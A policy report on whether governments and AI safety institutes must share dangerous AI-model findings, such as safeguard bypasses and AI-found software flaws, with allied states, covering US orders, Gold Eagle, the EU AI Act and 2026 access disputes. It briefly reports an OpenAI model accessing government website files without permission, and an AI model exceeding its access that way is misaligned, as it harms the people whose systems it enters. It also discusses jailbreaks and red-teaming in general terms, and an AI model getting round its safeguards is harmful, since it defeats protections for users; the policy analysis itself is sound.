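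*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on how to release AI models, takes this to the extreme case in which searching costs almost nothing and an attacker will find the flaw whether or not anyone discloses it. Secrecy would then mostly keep the flaw from people who weren't searching, such as IT staff at an ally's hospitals. This is a prediction, because rediscovery rates for AI-found flaws are still unknown.

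Some practitioners doubt that AI's ability to find bugs was much of a secret. CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, a Reuters analysis from May 2026, quotes an experienced researcher with early access to Mythos who said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking the bugs and fixing them without breaking anything. If that's right, a government gains less than it might hope by concealing a capability.

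Delay also makes a finding less useful to the partner. Musser and colleagues point out that some developers update their models continually, and that an attack or a defence may not work on the next version. A report that reaches Tokyo three months late may describe a bypass for a model that nobody runs any more. Software flaws tend to last longer, because people keep using old versions.

### Where the comparison is close

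A flaw that a model finds in a browser is an ordinary zero-day, so the VEP can apply to it with no change in principle.

The comparison fits less neatly when the discovery is that a known flaw is more serious than it seemed. The VEP leaves out publicly known flaws, so it isn't obvious that an agency has to submit one when only its seriousness is secret. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency, described how his team used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code remotely.

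The comparison is also close for a bypass in another country's model. Suppose an American intelligence service finds a way around the protections of a French model that ministries across Europe use to handle documents. If it tells the French government, the developer will soon learn of the bypass and block it. If it keeps quiet, it may be able to use the bypass against those ministries. Few American offices run the French model, so a fix would do little to protect the United States. American codebreakers were in a similar position with Soviet equipment in the early Cold War, although France, unlike the Soviet Union, is an ally.

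CAISI promptly reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, but this is poor evidence of what an American agency would do in the French case. OpenAI is an American company, and reporting the flaws protected its many American users.

The third close match is a finding that a government withholds to give itself time to secure its own systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests with Mythos had exposed flaws in classified American systems. A government can reasonably repair such flaws before describing them. It is less clear whether allies with the same kind of systems should have to wait until then to be told.

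### A thirty-day head start

Suppose an American agency tests an unreleased model and finds that it can uncover serious flaws in the software that governments run. To use invented numbers, suppose the United States and a partner each have 300 such flaws and could each repair ten a day with the model's help. The United States tells nobody for 30 days while it repairs all of its own flaws, then tells the partner, which finishes on day 60.

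If attackers take four months to get a comparable model, the delay does no harm. If they get one on day 45, the partner still has 150 open flaws. If the developer releases the model to the public on day 30, all 300 of the partner's flaws are still open when everyone can start looking for them.

The holder gains less from this silence than it seems, because it would have repaired ten flaws a day whether or not its partner knew. Not telling the partner reduces the risk of a leak and may give the United States priority access to the developer's engineers. American spies could also use some of the flaws in the meantime, which would be retention in the ordinary sense even if the government called it something else.

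The American repairs might even put the partner in more danger. Some will be to commercial software, whose vendors have to publish their patches, and attackers study patches. TechRadar's opinion article *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* cites an estimate that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026. A partner that doesn't know why these patches matter may treat them as routine and take weeks to install them.

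The two governments could instead delay jointly, with both learning of the flaws and starting repairs on day 0 and neither telling the public until both had finished. Including the partner would increase the risk of a leak. If it added three percentage points to the chance that attackers learn how to find the flaws, and a leak came halfway through, when each country had 150 open, the expected number of additional exposed flaws would be 0.03 × 300, or 9. If there were also a 10% chance that attackers would have the capability by day 30 anyway, a partner that had not been told would expect 0.10 × 300, or 30 exposed flaws.

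The United States and its partner are better off delaying jointly as long as telling the partner raises the chance of a leak by less than ten percentage points. The United States may still prefer not to tell the partner, because it bears half of the added leak risk and none of the partner's exposure. The holder of a software flaw similarly tends to undercount damage abroad.

Joint delay is harder to justify in larger groups. With five partners, each adding three points of risk, it exposes 135 flaws and saves 150. With six, it exposes 189 and saves 180. A government could reasonably delay jointly with a few close allies but refuse to include a large network. It would also have a fair case for going first alone if a partner couldn't yet begin repairs, or if the government knew that a hostile intelligence service was inside the partner's networks.

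The example is optimistic about how quickly people can repair flaws. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox bugs in time for a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but repairs to open-source software as a whole went much more slowly. Mythos had identified an estimated 6,202 serious flaws there, and Anthropic could confirm repairs to only 97 of them by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, as the law firm Skadden noted in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). That figure is low partly because Anthropic was deliberately reporting the flaws slowly, but thirty days would still be far too short to repair so many.

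### What a real head start achieved

Project Glasswing gave some large American firms access to Mythos about eight weeks before roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined on 2 June. Mosk compared the American firms with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded throughout. The American firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

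The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the drop in their share may overstate the gain for defenders. Mosk thinks the firms reached some flaws before attackers did. It's also possible that they found many extra flaws that nobody would have used, which would lower the share without preventing any attacks. Help Net Security's article gives this some support, reporting that the work of patching the most urgent flaws had stayed flat while total disclosures rose. Mosk also can't observe whether customers installed the patches.

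The excluded firms got some unexpected help from independent researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. An ally without early access might benefit in the same way, at least for commercial software, though outsiders cannot search its classified systems.

*Cybersecurity after Mythos* presents the case that an early lead in access to a capable model lasts. If each further flaw is harder to find than the one before, the easy flaws will be gone by the time attackers get such a model. That applies to the early holder's own software, but the flaws may remain in its partner's.

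In Glasswing, a company decided who got access first. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes the programme as an attempt to build a private-sector vulnerabilities equities process, and Aspen Digital asks whether such decisions will remain private and ad hoc or become publicly accountable. An ally that gets access a month later can't complain that another government withheld a finding, because the order may not have been any government's choice.

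### The case for withholding

An information hazard is true information that can do harm if the wrong people learn it. Knowledge of a software flaw is one example, but it usually concerns a single product. A method for getting dangerous work out of a model could help people find hundreds of flaws or develop a weapon, and if the model's weights are public, no developer can stop them from using it. Some people would use such a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get around models' safeguards.

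Each government that receives the method also has to store it. In TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, security executive Tyler Fordham said of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse that a vast central database is an inviting target for state hackers. A partner's copy would be one more target, with security that the holder can't inspect. The holder's own copy may be no safer, since the tools that the Shadow Brokers published were stolen from the NSA.

 

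Developers may also object to sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some avoid even acknowledging a bypass report, because a record of known risks could help someone who later sues them. Such a developer won't want a dozen foreign regulators to see its test results. If it responds by giving testers less access, every government learns less, including the partners that asked for more sharing.

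Developers do have some reasons to want findings shared. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. One bypass may work on several companies' models, so a company that insists on secrecy may be leaving its competitors' users exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements in reward programmes can bar researchers indefinitely from telling other developers or governments. A developer has a good claim to secrecy about an unreleased product or the design of its safeguards, but a much weaker claim to keep secret that the safeguards on a product already in use don't work.

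### Giving the warning without the method

A partner can often protect itself without learning how the testers got their result. It needs to know which model they tested, what the model did, how sure they are and how soon to act. It seldom needs the prompts or the testing software. Even with a bypass, only the developer needs the details, in order to repair it. The partner needs to know which model to stop using for sensitive work and when it can resume.

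Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division for private researchers. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers notify governments and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. An independent clearinghouse would tell all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. No government would get a head start, so any government that wants one has a reason to resist simultaneous notice.

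Governments already issue warnings about AI without describing a method of attack. In 2026 a joint Five Eyes statement warned that frontier AI could "fundamentally reshape cyber capabilities within months rather than years", according to Resilient Cyber. The British government wrote an open letter to business leaders after Anthropic announced Mythos. Neither warning was likely to teach an attacker much, but warnings this general also don't help a hospital decide which system to repair first.

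Officials may also ignore a warning that comes without evidence. Gazlay said that most vulnerabilities can safely go unpatched, and that "I need to see proof" before telling anyone to act. An allied official would probably want proof too, especially if the warning concerned a rival country's model.

The holder can prove a finding to a partner without revealing its method. With the developer's consent, the partner's own testers could use the model through the developer's servers and try to reproduce the result without having the weights. Or the holder could run the model against one of the partner's systems and tell the partner which flaws the model found. This wouldn't work for a secret set of test questions, because the questions are both the method and the finding. The partner could receive the scores and the test conditions, but would have to trust that the questions were good.

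In the thirty-day example, a warning without access to the model would let the partner disconnect its most exposed systems and get its engineers ready. But if the partner received the warning on day 0 and access only on day 30, it still couldn't start finding most of its 300 flaws until day 30.

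## What do current laws and agreements require AI institutes to share?

None of the main American or British texts requires an AI institute to tell a partner state about a dangerous finding. The clearest duty to share applies between members of the European Union and mostly concerns products already on the market. The other texts allow governments to share findings, but confidentiality promises to developers can prevent this.

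### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building, but the director doesn't need the developer's consent to make a decision. Breaking Defense pointed out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessments, although most of the system is voluntary.

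The order rules out compulsory licensing. Instead, the developer of a covered model may give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March and joins the scheme. American agencies could test it until 31 March, and then trusted partners such as banks and power companies might receive it. The order doesn't define "trusted partner", so Britain's AISI could be included, but it would start as much as a month after the Americans. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could avoid this delay by giving both governments access on the same day, though it might not want to annoy Washington. In the same month as the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

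The order sets no deadline for sharing the classified test results with developers and researchers, and doesn't define when sharing would be "appropriate". It also creates no enforceable legal right, so a developer that isn't given the results can't sue under it. Because the order doesn't mention allied governments, American officials who wanted to tell the British government that a model had crossed the threshold would have to follow the ordinary rules for releasing classified information, which generally allow sharing but don't require it.

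The order also covers only cyber capabilities. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected concerns from several colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One colleague, Theo Bearman, wanted the threshold to account for biological and chemical risks and for a model's ability to do AI research on its own. He also found no role for independent evaluators in the order's benchmarking. An ally that doubted an American assessment would therefore have no outside tester to ask.

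### What the administration has done since June

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and said the White House would discuss it with companies that Tuesday, but gave no details of its contents. The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

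The US government had already begun reviewing models informally. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, after which it was still unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. About 100 organisations had early access to models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them, so an allied institute that wanted access would not know what it had to show.

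De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some tests should stay secret, but she objects to keeping everything secret. American export controls long relied on public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A similar public threshold for AI would help allies as well as developers, because allies would at least know which models to ask about.

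Other critics object to who makes the decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that the order leaves the most important judgments to an intelligence agency with a culture of secrecy. The NSA has the expertise to judge how useful a model would be to an attacker, but it also has its own uses for such a model. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with companies to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

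Meanwhile, unclassified reporting may have decreased. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The story prompted Senator Budd's office to send the *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials.

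If the story is right, allies lost a source of American findings that they could read without permission or a security clearance. AISI kept publishing its own research, so US officials had easier access to British results than British officials had to American ones. But a pause in publication wouldn't stop CAISI from briefing AISI privately, and the two institutes may have continued to share findings that way.

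### How a flaw goes through Gold Eagle

The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with the help of AI, which opened on 14 July 2026. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Mondaq lists the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

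Suppose a company uses an AI model to examine a program that many hospitals run and reports 400 suspected flaws. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaws are real and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the platform the agency uses to work with vendors.

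The flaws then go through the coordinated disclosure procedure that CISA had before Gold Eagle existed. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA gives users time to install the patch before it publishes an advisory. If the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if no patch exists.

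CERT/CC, the disclosure centre at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that CISA would launch a successor to the platform, called VINCE-NT, on 17 September and require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November.

National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary and that the scheme is separate from the order's process for testing models. So an NSA finding that a model is dangerous doesn't automatically go to Gold Eagle, although a flaw the model discovers might. Gold Eagle also can't order a vendor to fix its product. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that the government promised too much, but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

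### Can an intelligence agency keep what companies submit?

Gold Eagle gives the government early knowledge of many unpatched flaws. The NSA is part of one of the departments that manage Gold Eagle, and the order required the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting it up. A company might reasonably worry that it was giving an intelligence service new ways to break into other people's computers.

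The most relevant public safeguard is an exception in the VEP charter. CISA says that flaws people report to it for coordinated disclosure are not subject to a VEP decision. The interagency board therefore cannot vote to keep them secret, and CISA takes them to the vendor.

This exception may not cover everything in Gold Eagle. Some submissions could fail to meet CISA's disclosure standards, and it isn't clear what happens to those. The order also directs the clearinghouse to find flaws as well as receive them. If an NSA engineer working with Gold Eagle finds a new flaw in a router, the agency could argue that the flaw belongs in the ordinary VEP, where the board can vote to retain it. Keeping a flaw out of the VEP also doesn't by itself stop an agency from exploiting it while the vendor prepares a patch.

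The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share information about threats and flaws with the government, and it limits what agencies may do with that information. Agencies may use it to protect computer systems, identify threats and vulnerabilities, prevent serious harm and investigate certain crimes, but the list does not include collecting foreign intelligence. An agency would therefore have trouble justifying the use of a submitted flaw to spy on a foreign ministry, though the limits don't apply to a flaw it found independently.

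The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A senior White House official told The Record in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. A lapse would also remove the limits on how agencies could use new submissions, unless a contract or another rule replaced them.

So the public rules make it hard for an agency to justify keeping a submitted flaw secret, at least while the Act is in force, but outsiders can't check whether agencies follow the rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the launch announcement left the rules for sharing and protecting sensitive information unclear.

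The White House's launch statement for Gold Eagle (2026) names American departments, American infrastructure companies and open-source partners, but no foreign agencies. If Gold Eagle receives a report of a flaw in a German program, the German vendor should hear about it, but the German government may have to wait for the public advisory. An unpublished arrangement for sharing with foreign governments could exist, since the announcement gives few details about who receives the results.

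Allied agencies do work together on general advice. On 15 July, a day after the launch, CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The guide helps a Dutch company run a disclosure programme, but it doesn't warn the company about any particular flaw that Gold Eagle holds.

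### Agreements between the institutes

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. Their institutes were to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum is a statement of intentions and sets no deadline for telling the other side about a dangerous result.

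The two governments returned to the subject in September 2025 in the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broader memorandum that also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing. It called for CAISI and AISI to work together on measuring models and understanding the most advanced capabilities, and to exchange staff. It isn't legally binding either. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the US had suspended the deal over trade disagreements. The institutes could keep cooperating without it, but including their work in a wider agreement means that disputes over matters such as food standards and digital taxes can disrupt it.

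A larger group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In their founding statement, the members planned for joint tests and for sharing results from national evaluations where appropriate, so each member decides what to send.

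The network's first joint exercise used a model whose weights Meta had already released, and it covered general knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages. This let the members compare their methods without revealing a developer's secrets. The exercise gave little indication of what they would do with a finding that one member wanted to withhold.

Britain and the United States have gone further in practice than these texts require. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint reports. Joint testing makes it difficult for either government to withhold findings from the other, because both see the results at the same time. But either can decline to test the next model jointly.

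### What institutes promise developers

In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies, so the developers knew from the start that Britain would be involved. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

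The public announcement didn't include the confidentiality terms, but the June 2026 order gives a better idea of what such terms cover. Under the voluntary framework, the government's access to a covered model comes with requirements for confidentiality, intellectual property protection, cybersecurity and nondisclosure. The order also provides for limits on how the government may use the model. Strict limits on use could stop an agency from using a model for espionage, but a strict nondisclosure term could also stop it from warning an ally.

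Such a term works much like originator control, except that the originator is a company. Suppose CAISI finds a safeguard bypass in an unreleased model, and its agreement lets it share results only with the developer's consent. The developer might let CAISI tell AISI, which cannot punish it, but not the European Commission, which can fine it. The Commission would then know less than AISI because the developer wanted to avoid a fine, not because of American intelligence interests.

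American law gives these promises some force even without a contract. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The design of an unreleased safeguard is probably a trade secret, but the bare statement that a model can break into a browser probably isn't once the model is on sale. Officials in a hurry may withhold a finding rather than work out whether it contains a trade secret.

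Britain relies on its own agreements with developers. The government has published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither is legally binding, so a developer that thought AISI had shared too much could offer it less access next time.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office evaluate such a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger that could do serious harm across the EU.

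Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a developer's model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, where every member state has a seat, before it evaluates a model. Article 92 doesn't require the office to share the results with the board. If an evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. So the developer is likely to learn of the problem, but a national government might hear only that the office planned an evaluation.

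Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public or national security. But it does not affect their existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission and member states may also give confidential information, when necessary, to regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements.

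This last permission may not cover AI institutes. Suppose the AI Office discovers a bypass in an American model that hospitals use in both France and Britain. Article 78 would let it send the details to a British "regulatory authority" under a suitable arrangement. AISI has experts who could use those details, but it may not count as a regulatory authority because it has no power to regulate anyone. CAISI has the same problem. The office could still warn both institutes without revealing the confidential details.

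Article 79 comes closest to requiring states to share findings with partner states. When a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the Act's rules and that the problem extends beyond its own country, it must inform the Commission and the other member states "without undue delay" of the results of its evaluation and what it has required the company to do.

This duty mostly doesn't apply to intelligence services, because the Act leaves national security to the member states. For example, a French market regulator that finds a dangerous fault in a medical chatbot used across Europe has to tell Germany, but the Act doesn't require a French intelligence service to tell anyone if it finds the same fault while looking for a way into foreign hospitals.

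### Duty, permission and prohibition

The table sets out how each text treats the sharing of a finding.

| Text | Who must hear, and when | What it permits | What restricts sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no deadline | Telling allies under the ordinary classification rules | Secrecy of the assessments, and nondisclosure terms with developers |
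| Gold Eagle and CISA's disclosure process | The vendor, then the public, on a flexible schedule | Publication after 45 days if the vendor won't cooperate | Secrecy until users have had time to patch |
| US-UK memoranda of 2024 and 2025 | Nobody, as a matter of law | Exchange of information and joint work | National law and promises to developers |
| International network of institutes | Nobody, as a matter of law | Joint tests and exchange of results | Each member's own judgment |
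| Agreements with developers | The developer, if the terms require it | Sharing to which the developer consents | Nondisclosure terms and trade-secret law |
| AI Act, Article 79 | The Commission and all member states, without undue delay, if a breach extends across borders | Not applicable | The exclusion of national security |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Board, but only for consultation before the evaluation | Compulsory access for the AI Office | Article 78 |
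| AI Act, Article 78 | Nobody | Warnings, and exchange with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Protection of trade secrets and security interests |

The restrictions on sharing are mostly laws or contracts, while the promises to share with allies are mostly statements of intent. An American tester could be prosecuted for sending the British government too much, but would break none of these rules by sending nothing. This gives a cautious official a reason to withhold a finding even when no spy agency wants it.

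## Have governments already withheld AI findings from their partners?

The American government has asked or ordered companies to keep AI models from its partners several times, usually for a few weeks. There is much less evidence that any government has kept a finding from its partners. The clearest example of a missing finding is a report that the United States never published, and the people who described the report blamed domestic politics.

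### An unpublished American report

In October 2024 NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia. A few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They also found weaknesses in NIST's guidance on testing AI. The report on the exercise was finished near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST didn't publish it.

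WIRED revealed this in August 2025. Its sources said the report was one of several AI documents NIST had held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The sources were anonymous, so the motive is less certain than the fact that the report was never published.

This is a weak example of withholding from partners, because NIST did not publish the report but could still have sent it privately to the British. Staff from the companies that supplied the systems also took part in the exercise, so they could start fixing the flaws. Other developers and foreign institutes lost more, since they might have learned where the American guidance fell short. NIST could withhold the report without an intelligence agency wanting the findings or anyone judging them dangerous.

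### Mythos reaches London before Brussels

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AISI tested the model that month and published an assessment. The test included an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI described as small and weakly defended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

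European authorities waited much longer for access. Until then, they could read AISI's assessment but couldn't check it or try the model on their own systems. Anthropic chose the early users itself, so the wait is poor evidence that the American government withheld anything from Europe.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand access to a model, but the Commission could not use that power until 2 August 2026. The Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company doesn't offer in Europe.

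### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure it complied, the company switched both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

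The government cited national security but didn't explain its specific concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic wrote that the bypass was narrow, that a demonstration had found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

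Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, since the order had just cut off a product that the company said hundreds of millions of people used. The US government may also have known more than it told the company. It has not published its own account, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials overreacted to a trivial bypass or were protecting details of a serious one.

The order came three days after the launch of Fable 5 and ten days after the executive order on frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the two orders as the clearest signs yet that governments are making access to the best models a security matter. It raises the concern that decisions about who may use them are quietly moving out of open political debate.

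Partners lost access to the models and were not told why. In the weeks before Fable's launch, AISI, the American government and private groups had tested its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. British testers were therefore well placed to judge whether the new bypass mattered. No public record shows whether Washington told them about it.

This doesn't look like retention in the VEP's sense. Officials alerted the developer and took the model away from nearly everyone, whereas a government that wanted to exploit a bypass would leave the model online and avoid alerting its developer. They withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

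### Lists of approved users

Before that directive ended, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices made a similar request, asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relied on one unnamed source for this and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The officials cited security concerns.

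CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations in their restricted-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House said that taking part was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

If the scheme is voluntary, a foreign government that wants access can ask the developer. If the White House has a veto, the foreign government has to persuade American officials, who may already know what the model can do and have no duty to disclose it.

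### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although comparable American bodies had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

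That letter makes the Mythos 5.1 case one of the best documented, but it doesn't establish why Anthropic left AISI out. The company told reporters that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, but didn't explain the restriction. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

On 24 September Politico offered another explanation, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately.

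Some later accounts call the request an order or a ban. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from examining Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but the date of the request isn't public, and Anthropic could have decided on its own to start with American customers. Mint wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request.

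The senior American official who spoke to Politico said that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

AISI's own record complicates that last claim. In the same letter, de Zoete wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. AISI had also tested Fable 5 before its launch in June. Both tests could fit a policy of American testing first if the American agencies had finished sooner. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

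President Trump opposes international regulation of AI, which he has called a "globalist scheme". He could refuse common rules and still share findings about a dangerous model with allies such as Britain. But his administration treats access for allies as something for Washington to grant, in whatever order suits American security.

The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying that AISI continued to work closely with the American government and both companies, and that "these risks do not stop at national borders". That week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on a single set of principles and standards. Britain would find it hard to sustain that role if its own testers couldn't see the leading models.

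Fear of leaks is a reasonable argument for the American approach, but Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has inadvertently weakened it. He told the Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he's right, theft from the companies is a much larger risk than a leak from AISI, and it remains even if AISI never receives the model.

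### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The best evidence for this came the next day in a London speech by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He said Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

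Narayan had lobbied for the change, so he was announcing his own success. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond. But Washington would soon deny an agreement that a minister had invented, and AISI's later testing supports what he said.

He gave no terms for the arrangement, such as how early AISI would get a model, whether American agencies would still go first, or whether AISI could share its results with other governments. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

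The other reports suggest that Washington allowed access without guaranteeing it. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, though they could presumably still refuse. The reports concern only Britain, so they give Japan, Australia or the European Union no reason to expect the same treatment.

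Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But if the White House request explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the interruption lasted at least 40 days. It may have lasted even longer for that model, because Narayan spoke about the latest generation of models in general and didn't say that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

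In the same week, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The US government should therefore learn more about unwanted model behaviour, some of which will affect other countries. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission.

### The December results

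The first published sign that the restored access worked in practice came on 1 December, when AISI reported on GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So at least one American developer gave AISI an unreleased model that autumn. The test doesn't show whether Anthropic, which had left AISI out in September, did the same.

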